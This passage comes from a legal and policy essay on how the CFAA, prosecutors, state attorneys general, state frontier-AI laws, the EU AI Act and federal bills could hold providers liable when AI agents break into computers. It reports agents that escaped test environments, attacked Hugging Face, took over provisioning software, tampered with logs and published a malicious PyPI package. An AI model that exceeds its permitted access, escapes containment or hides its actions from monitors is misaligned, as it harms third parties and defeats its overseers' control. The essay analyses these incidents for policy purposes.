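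*Morris* would prevent an attacker from defending himself by saying that an agent went beyond his instructions. For example, a criminal who told an agent to break into one company's network would have no such defense if the agent also crashed ten others.

The analogy is much weaker for a model under test. Morris wanted his program to enter strangers' computers and gave it the means to do so, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to stay on its own test machines. The *Morris* court quoted a Senate report according to which Congress meant to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. That phrase fairly describes leaving a hacking test connected to the internet.

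The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI most resembles the worm, because strangers' computers ran it without any further command. But Anthropic had told the model that it was working in a simulation, and nobody at the company is known to have wanted the package to reach real users.

Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal court in Georgia allowed a claim over a remote software update that accidentally damaged a car's system. Porsche, like Morris, meant to enter the machines that its software damaged. Neither case supports treating an agent's choice of target as its provider's choice.

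### What a victim could claim under the statute

The CFAA lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator. Usually the loss must reach $5,000 within a year, but this minimum doesn't apply to intrusions that injure someone, interfere with medical care, threaten public health or safety, or damage certain government computers.

The definition of loss suits hacking well because it includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems, as well as revenue lost because of an interruption in service. In *Power Ventures*, Facebook met the threshold with the hours its employees had spent investigating and responding. The court in *Intel v. Hamidi* excluded this kind of cost under California's trespass law.

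In the earlier hypothetical, the victim of a $200,000 intrusion could recover $140,000 under the CFAA, including the cost of the investigation, but only $50,000 in an ordinary tort claim. It would probably still bear the loss of confidentiality and the compensation it owed its customers. The man who lost a place in the queue for a gym class would recover nothing, because his loss was far below the CFAA's $5,000 minimum.

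The CFAA thus covers most of the relevant losses, but in its current form it can't replace strict liability. A victim who sues has to prove the same violation as a prosecutor, including the intention to enter without authorisation. The victim needs to show only that the violation was more likely than not, but this lower standard of proof doesn't help if no employee had the intention. The statute also rules out civil claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software, and a provider would cite that exclusion against any victim who argued that the provider had trained its model badly.

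*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and legal experts over whether to rely on the CFAA, the Federal Trade Commission's rules or a new federal law, with no clear answer in existing law. Congress could settle the question by amending the CFAA's civil claim so that whoever runs an agent is liable for its intrusions as if they had intended the entry. Because the last offence in the table requires no fault about the damage, this would amount to strict liability for the losses the statute already lists. The amendment would resemble the no-fault proposal on LessWrong but apply only in civil cases.

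Even that amendment might not raise damages enough. In the worked example, $140,000 per intrusion is too little to make a strictly liable provider buy the safeguard, so Congress would have to add an amount for stolen confidential data.

Hugging Face has not taken any of this to court. According to AFP, Delangue ruled out legal action only for the time being, and two days later he called for changes to American law to deal with such attacks. The CFAA gives victims two years to sue, so the company could in principle still do so until July 2028. The public interest law group mentioned earlier brought the suit that is already under way. Constantin quotes the group's claim that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", which a CFAA plaintiff would also need a court to accept.

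### What prosecutors can do about providers

On June 2, 2026, about six weeks before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. As Cohen and colleagues explain, it directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA enforcement against anyone who uses AI to illegally enter or damage a computer. The order specifically includes people who use agents to obtain data illegally for later criminal use.

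An executive order can change which cases prosecutors pursue but not the elements of a crime. Cohen and colleagues think the order increases the risk for companies that test agents with fewer safeguards. It may do so by making an investigation more likely, but its wording fits a provider whose agent escapes a test much less well than it fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal data.

To convict a provider whose customer used its model to hack, prosecutors would have to show that the provider was an accomplice. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that this requires purposeful help, and that knowing about customers' crimes is usually not enough. It contrasts two prosecutions. Employees of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited advertisements for prostitution to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two officers pleaded guilty,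 and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from officials, but it gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

A provider that sells the same coding model to everyone looks more like FedEx than Backpage, even if it knows that some customers are criminals. It would look like Backpage if its staff helped an attacker rewrite his requests to get past the model's filters. Criminal law therefore gives providers little reason to watch their customers more closely, although close monitoring is the most important precaution against misuse.

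Prosecutors may have more options if an intrusion kills someone, because some homicide offences require only recklessness. Just Security's examples suggest that convicting a company would still be hard. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died when a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire, but a jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been watching a video, and found no basis for charging Uber.

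In *People v. Knoller*, a California woman was tried for murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. She had received many warnings and knew of about 30 incidents in which the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs. The jury convicted her, but the courts later disagreed about what the murder charge required. An AI provider whose systems had escaped many times in similar ways would be in a worse position than one facing its first escape.

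### The states' actions over the Hugging Face attack

On August 3, 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They said the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and told it to preserve 11 categories of evidence, including records of earlier intrusions and employees' complaints about safeguards. They also demanded that it stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it showed that it could do so safely. A letter can't force a company to stop anything, but destroying evidence after receiving one can lead to penalties in a later lawsuit.

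Three weeks later, Alabama's attorney general went further, announcing a subpoena (a legal demand for documents and information) to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Senator Hawley opened his own inquiry in September (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

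California Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that agents also attacked code repositories, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information. Neither of the suit's two legal grounds requires the state to prove that OpenAI intended a break-in.

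The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is unlawful if it violates some other law, so the state has to prove whatever that law requires. To decide whether a practice is unfair, courts often weigh its harm against its usefulness, much as they do in a negligence case. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state needs to show only that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to mislead the public, even if nobody at the company meant to deceive.

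The other ground is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares. Courts disagree about its modern scope. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held makers of lead paint responsible for hazards in older homes because they had promoted the paint while knowing it was dangerous. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to extend nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous brings his case closer to *ConAgra*, but he would still have to persuade a court that a risk to computers everywhere interferes with a public right.

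Neither ground is strict liability for intrusions, though states are willing to plead strict liability against AI companies. Florida pleaded strict liability, negligence and nuisance in June over harms from ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

California wants court orders to end the alleged practices and nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any resulting profits, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

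OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI company had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

### How well public enforcement deters intrusions

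A civil penalty doesn't depend on what the victim lost, so it avoids the problems of pure economic loss and of intrusions that damage nothing. But the total depends heavily on how a court counts violations, because the two defendants together would owe $5,000 for each violation.

| What the court counts as a violation (hypothetical) | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
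| Each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action the agents took in that attack | 17,000 | $85 million |

Penalties can be much larger when the violation is a misleading statement, because a court may count every copy of the statement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. Misleading statements about safety could therefore cost a provider with hundreds of millions of users more than the intrusions would. This gives providers a good reason to be honest about safeguards, but they could also respond by promising less.

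If a court counted each intrusion as one violation, the $5,000 penalty would be far below the roughly $167,000 per intrusion needed to make the safeguard in the worked example worth buying. A federal judge can fine a company up to $500,000 for a felony, or twice the loss if that is higher, so criminal fines could reach that average if one intrusion in three led to a conviction. But prosecutors are unlikely to get close to that rate because they have to prove intention beyond reasonable doubt.

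A conviction also wouldn't guarantee that the victim recovers the cost of its investigation. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the main federal restitution statute doesn't cover the cost of a private investigation that a victim conducts on its own initiative.

Public bodies have an advantage in obtaining evidence because they can issue subpoenas before they sue. According to Xinhua, California says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, the voluntary reports of 2026 omitted most of the incidents. A state can also investigate on behalf of victims who don't know they were hacked.

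Subpoenas don't guarantee cooperation, however. Bonta alleges that OpenAI responded mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A court may have to decide how much the company must hand over.

Enforcement is also selective. The letter, Alabama's subpoena and California's suit all target OpenAI, although models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had also entered other companies' systems. One reason to start with OpenAI is that its agents carried out the largest known attack. But attorneys general have limited staff and answer to voters, so they are more likely to pursue a famous case than dozens of small intrusions that together do as much harm. A provider therefore can't predict its penalty from the harm its models cause, though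 it could under a well-designed strict liability rule.

Selective enforcement may still deter providers. Those that watched OpenAI face inquiries from both parties have good reason to check their test environments, whatever the penalty. A court order could also require specific precautions, which damages can't do. These effects are strongest in the testing case, where the provider is easy to identify and the mistakes are relatively easy to explain to a judge.

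### Whether a no-fault corporate offence would be fair

A legislature could remove the need to prove intention by making it an offence for a company's AI agent to enter a computer without authorisation, however careful the company had been. American law already has a few offences of this kind, mostly concerning food, drugs and pollution. The president of a supermarket chain was fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, and in *United States v. Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, although the government hadn't proved that he meant to break the law.

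The case for such an offence is stronger for companies than for people. A company can't go to prison, it chose to run the agent, and it knows far more about the risks than the stranger whose computer the agent entered. A fine would also penalize companies for intrusions whose victims lost too little to sue.

Strict criminal liability would convict even providers that took every reasonable precaution, although a conviction is supposed to mean that the defendant deserves blame. The harm to a convicted company can go well beyond the fine, since it may lose government contracts. Customers would also learn less from a conviction about whether a provider had been careless. Civil strict liability could create a similar financial incentive without condemning anyone, and the money would go to the victim.

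A small fixed fine would be easier to defend, particularly if the law treated it as a regulatory penalty. It would be too small to make serious precautions worth their cost, but it could support a duty to report intrusions by giving the authorities a formal reason to examine each one.

Under a British law in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty of an offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it can show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. A similar offence for AI intrusions would let prosecutors act without proving what anyone at the provider intended, but a provider that could prove it had been careful would have a defence. This seems fairer than convicting every company whose agent breaks in. But it is close to negligence with the burden of proof reversed, so the careful provider in the worked example would still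 pay nothing for its remaining $0.8 million of harm.

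## Safety rules that apply before harm occurs

A safety regulator can order a provider to take precautions and punish it for skipping them, even if no intrusion has happened. This enforcement doesn't depend on a victim noticing the harm, tracing it and suing. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules for the most capable AI models, but those rules mostly target disasters far larger than the intrusions of 2026.

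### When rules work better than lawsuits

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that determine whether regulation or liability controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability lets the company that would have to pay choose its own precautions, so it works better where companies understand their risks better than officials do. That is true of much AI development. An official could only guess how strongly a provider should reward caution during training, for example. But an official doesn't need to understand training to require that hacking tests run on machines with no route to the internet. A regulator may also know things that no single provider does. Irregular's mistake affected several of its customers,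 and an authority that received reports from all of them could have spotted the common cause.

The second factor favours regulation when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. In Ramakrishnan's example, a strictly liable provider with too few assets chooses the $10 million safety regime, even though the $200 million regime is best for society. A regulator could require the better regime and fine the provider for refusing. Fines of $1 million a day, the maximum in one bill now before Congress, would cancel out the $190 million saving in 190 days, while the provider could still pay them.

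Regulation also works better than liability when injurers often escape lawsuits. In the worked example, the provider doesn't buy the safeguard if victims trace only one intrusion in four. A rule requiring the safeguard would still work, though somebody has to check that the provider obeys it. Checking for an open internet connection is fairly simple.

Liability usually costs less to run than safety rules, because courts act only after an accident, while regulators and companies spend money on compliance all the time. The difference is small for hacking tests, because there are few leading providers and one inspection of a test environment can cover thousands of runs. Inspecting every business that gives an agent its passwords would cost far more, so lawsuits are better suited to careless deployers.

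*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone. Regulation alone fails to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator's information is imperfect, and liability alone fails because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. A minimum standard restrains providers that expect never to pay damages, and liability gives other providers a reason to do more than the standard requires.

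Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion, although most of his article defends negligence law. He thinks liability alone is inadequate and partly counterproductive, because it discourages providers from investigating and disclosing new dangers. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that providers do both.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The largest of these developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Such an incident could involve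 a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or, as Mayer Brown (2025) notes, a model evading the control of its developer or user.

California's legislators therefore had in mind something like the Hugging Face attack, but much larger. The duty to report incidents has a similarly high threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED reported that OpenAI did not have to report the attack to the state.

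Another reason, according to KQED, is that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That exclusion seems narrower than KQED suggests. It exempts tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which is a separate category of incident, whereas ExploitGym tested hacking. Since METR found that agents had tried to tamper with logs, California could at least have asked whether this category applied. To apply it, the state would also have had to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

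A developer must report a qualifying incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but doesn't have to tell the public. According to the law firm O'Melveny, large developers must also regularly send the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The attorney general enforces penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Each company writes its own framework, so it can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute review that found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

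An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, quoted by Ramakrishnan, required protocols against "critical harm", including harm from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended act, SB 53 and a new Illinois law, SB 315, as sharing one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. The amended RAISE Act and SB 315 therefore probably don't cover most small intrusions either.

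Illinois went further by requiring independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An auditor might discover that a company had left a connection open after promising to isolate its tests, but could do less if the company had made no such promise.

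In October, three months after the Hugging Face attack, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described the three state laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That emphasis was partly a reaction to Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a tougher California bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. The penalties in the three laws do not compensate a company hacked by an AI agent.

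### The European Union's duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act covers more models. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains that the Act's threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's, and that the European Commission can add models below it case by case. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce risks to society at large. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

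A serious incident can involve serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so the duty to report doesn't require a death or $1 billion of damage. It is still doubtful whether stolen credentials and a few weeks of staff time would qualify. The act also generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. KQED reports that one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was pre-release, and a provider could argue that testing such a model is exempt.

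The act is better suited to agents that customers already use. If a provider learned that its released agent often broke into websites to finish ordinary tasks, it would have to assess whether this posed a risk to society and, if so, reduce it. A single break-in that cancelled a gym booking wouldn't be a large enough risk, but a tendency to break into websites across millions of copies of the agent might be.

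### Rules aimed at small intrusions

The most detailed federal proposal would lower the threshold for reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no injury results. A developer would have to report the incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it had occurred. Large developers would also have to submit a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

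This could have made a difference to OpenAI. One of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May 2026. If that was a loss of control, the report would have been due about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On July 5, the company found that agents had taken over the program that supplied its test machines with software, and a report on that would have been due by July 8, three days before the attack began. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and OpenAI could have argued that agents still inside its own network were under control. An official would also have had to read the report and act on it quickly.

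The obvious rule for testing is to require that AI systems be isolated. The FRONTIER Act would not impose this rule directly, but the Under Secretary could include it in the minimum requirements they would write for safety frameworks. The bill's own list of topics mentions cybersecurity only as a way to protect a model's weights from theft, not as a way to contain agents.

A second rule would require providers to monitor their agents during tests and stop any that leave the assigned target. OpenAI wrote after the attack that it needed better monitoring of internal testing, according to KQED. Under the bill, outside experts would assess how the very largest developers monitor risks, including those from using models internally. The experts would look for catastrophic risks, but monitoring that can detect an impending catastrophe should also detect an agent entering a third party's server.

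Legislators have paid less attention to keeping logs. The EU AI Act requires automatic records for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but an assistant that books gym classes wouldn't normally count as high-risk. A useful rule would make providers keep agents' transcripts for at least two years, the time the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act gives victims to sue. Customers would lose some privacy, so the rule should limit who may search the transcripts and for what purposes.

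Requiring developers to notify victims may be the cheapest improvement. KQED points out that a hacked company in California must disclose a data breach, but no comparable public disclosure rule applies to a developer whose model did the hacking. The FRONTIER Act's reporting section would not fill this gap, because its incident reports would be confidential. State attorneys general could ask to receive them, but the public would get only anonymised annual totals, starting in 2028.

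A duty to notify victims would also make liability a stronger deterrent. If it let victims trace every intrusion instead of one in four, a strictly liable provider in the worked example would buy the safeguard even if no rule required it. The duty would need a penalty for failing to notify, because liability also gives providers a reason to conceal intrusions.

In the customer-task case, a regulator could require agents to stop when a website refuses them access, and to ask the customer before doing anything they can't undo. Either rule would have protected the person who lost a place in the gym's queue. But the state laws and the FRONTIER Act are about catastrophic risk, and few intrusions by ordinary assistants will be nearly that serious.

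### Federal bills and the states' power to act

The FRONTIER Act's main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to House committees on July 23. In June the two had published a much broader draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

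The later bill would override less state law. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Generally applicable state laws would survive, and these should include ordinary negligence claims. A strict liability statute like Rhode Island's singles out AI developers, but it should also survive because it falls outside the three areas. A state law requiring developers to notify victims would be less likely to survive, since a provider could argue that it is a transparency rule.

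The Senate has no equivalent text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes talks among Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

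In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, partly because it would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. Anthropic said it would rewrite the bill's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". OpenAI had made its own proposal in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's proposal would turn the states' approach into national law and then stop the states from adding to it.

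| Proposal | Government's power over a dangerous model | Effect on liability and state law |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days | Overrides state rules in three areas but keeps general laws |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Officials could block a release, and the company could challenge this in court | Creates a duty of care and overrides state AI laws |
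| Anthropic's draft | The government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Overrides some state laws |
| Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft | Developers that skipped federal evaluations could face fines of at least $1 million a day | Creates new kinds of civil liability |

Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* outlines Blackburn's plan. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* described the plan as unlikely to advance in that form.

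The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is strong. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could lead to ten years in prison. But the Secretary could use the power only against an imminent catastrophic risk, defined by the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The events in May probably wouldn't have given him grounds to stop OpenAI's tests.

For victims of small intrusions, the wording on state law matters more than the emergency powers. If Congress overrode all state laws on AI development without giving hacked companies a federal claim, it could block a state's strict liability statute. The Senate draft's duty of care might help these companies, but without a published text, it is unclear whether victims could sue over a breach or only the government could.

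### Combining certification with liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a federal agency that would review AI systems and certify those it found safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would be strictly liable for any harm those systems caused. The makers and sellers of certified systems would be liable only for negligence.

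The result depends on what the agency requires. In the worked example, the provider can buy the safeguard alone or also pay for the research that cuts the remaining four intrusions to one. The table excludes the cost of certification and assumes that victims trace every intrusion and recover their full losses.

| Rule (hypothetical) | What the provider buys | Provider's yearly result | Combined result for provider and victims |
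|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no certification | Safeguard and research | +$0.2m | +$0.2m |
| Certification requires the safeguard | Safeguard only | +$0.5m | −$0.3m |
| Certification requires both | Safeguard and research | +$0.4m | +$0.2m |

If the agency requires only the safeguard, certification leaves society worse off than plain strict liability, because the provider loses its reason to fund the research. If the agency knows about the research and requires it too, society does equally well under either rule. Scherer's plan is therefore most attractive where the agency knows which precautions work. The agency could then certify a test environment with some confidence. It would need to do so to cover the testing case, which certifying only the products on sale would miss.

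A safe harbour goes further by protecting a company from suit altogether if it meets a standard. Dean Ball has suggested this kind of immunity for providers that accept a specialised regulator. Under a safe harbour, a victim couldn't win even by proving that the provider had ignored a cheap precaution the standard omitted. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* says the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have protected a different group, the licensed organisations that check developers' safety. Such a shield might attract more organisations to the work, but it would also remove one penalty for doing it badly. The FRONTIER Act would at least require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence for certain serious failures.

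The mildest combination treats compliance as evidence of care, as American negligence law usually does already. A jury may consider that a company obeyed the relevant safety rules but still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. A compliant provider that expected to lose 30% of its cases would still pay for the research in the worked example, as it would under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. The standard would then set a minimum without removing the reason to exceed it. However, providers would get less certainty in return for complying, so they would have less reason to support the standard.

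### How rules can fall behind

Ramakrishnan describes an enormous gap in technical knowledge between frontier developers and nearly everyone else, including regulators and academic experts. This gap supports Weil's doubts about safety rules for frontier AI when the rules cover the details of training, but it hardly supports doubts about a rule that requires a provider to disconnect a network cable.

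The FRONTIER Act would require a developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would have to be independent of the AI industry and report at least every six months, and the developer would have to give it access to unredacted records. But the developer would still choose the verifier, and the verifier might have as much trouble as a victim's lawyer in finding experts without ties to the leading companies.

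Rules can also go out of date. The Carnegie Endowment describes the criticism that SB 1047's fixed threshold might eventually cover routine models while missing smaller ones that achieve dangerous abilities through more efficient training. Newsom made a similar point in his veto message, warning that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its threshold for computing power but not lower it. If a model trained with less computing power became very good at hacking, the Under Secretary couldn't extend the law to its developer. The European Commission could extend the EU's rules in that situation.

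A separate Carnegie Endowment proposal (2025) would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models rather than the models themselves. Financial regulators often work this way because banks' products change faster than the rules. A regulator could require good testing procedures throughout a company without deciding in advance which of its models were dangerous. But this approach would miss small companies running agents on open-weight models, and those companies are also the least able to pay damages.
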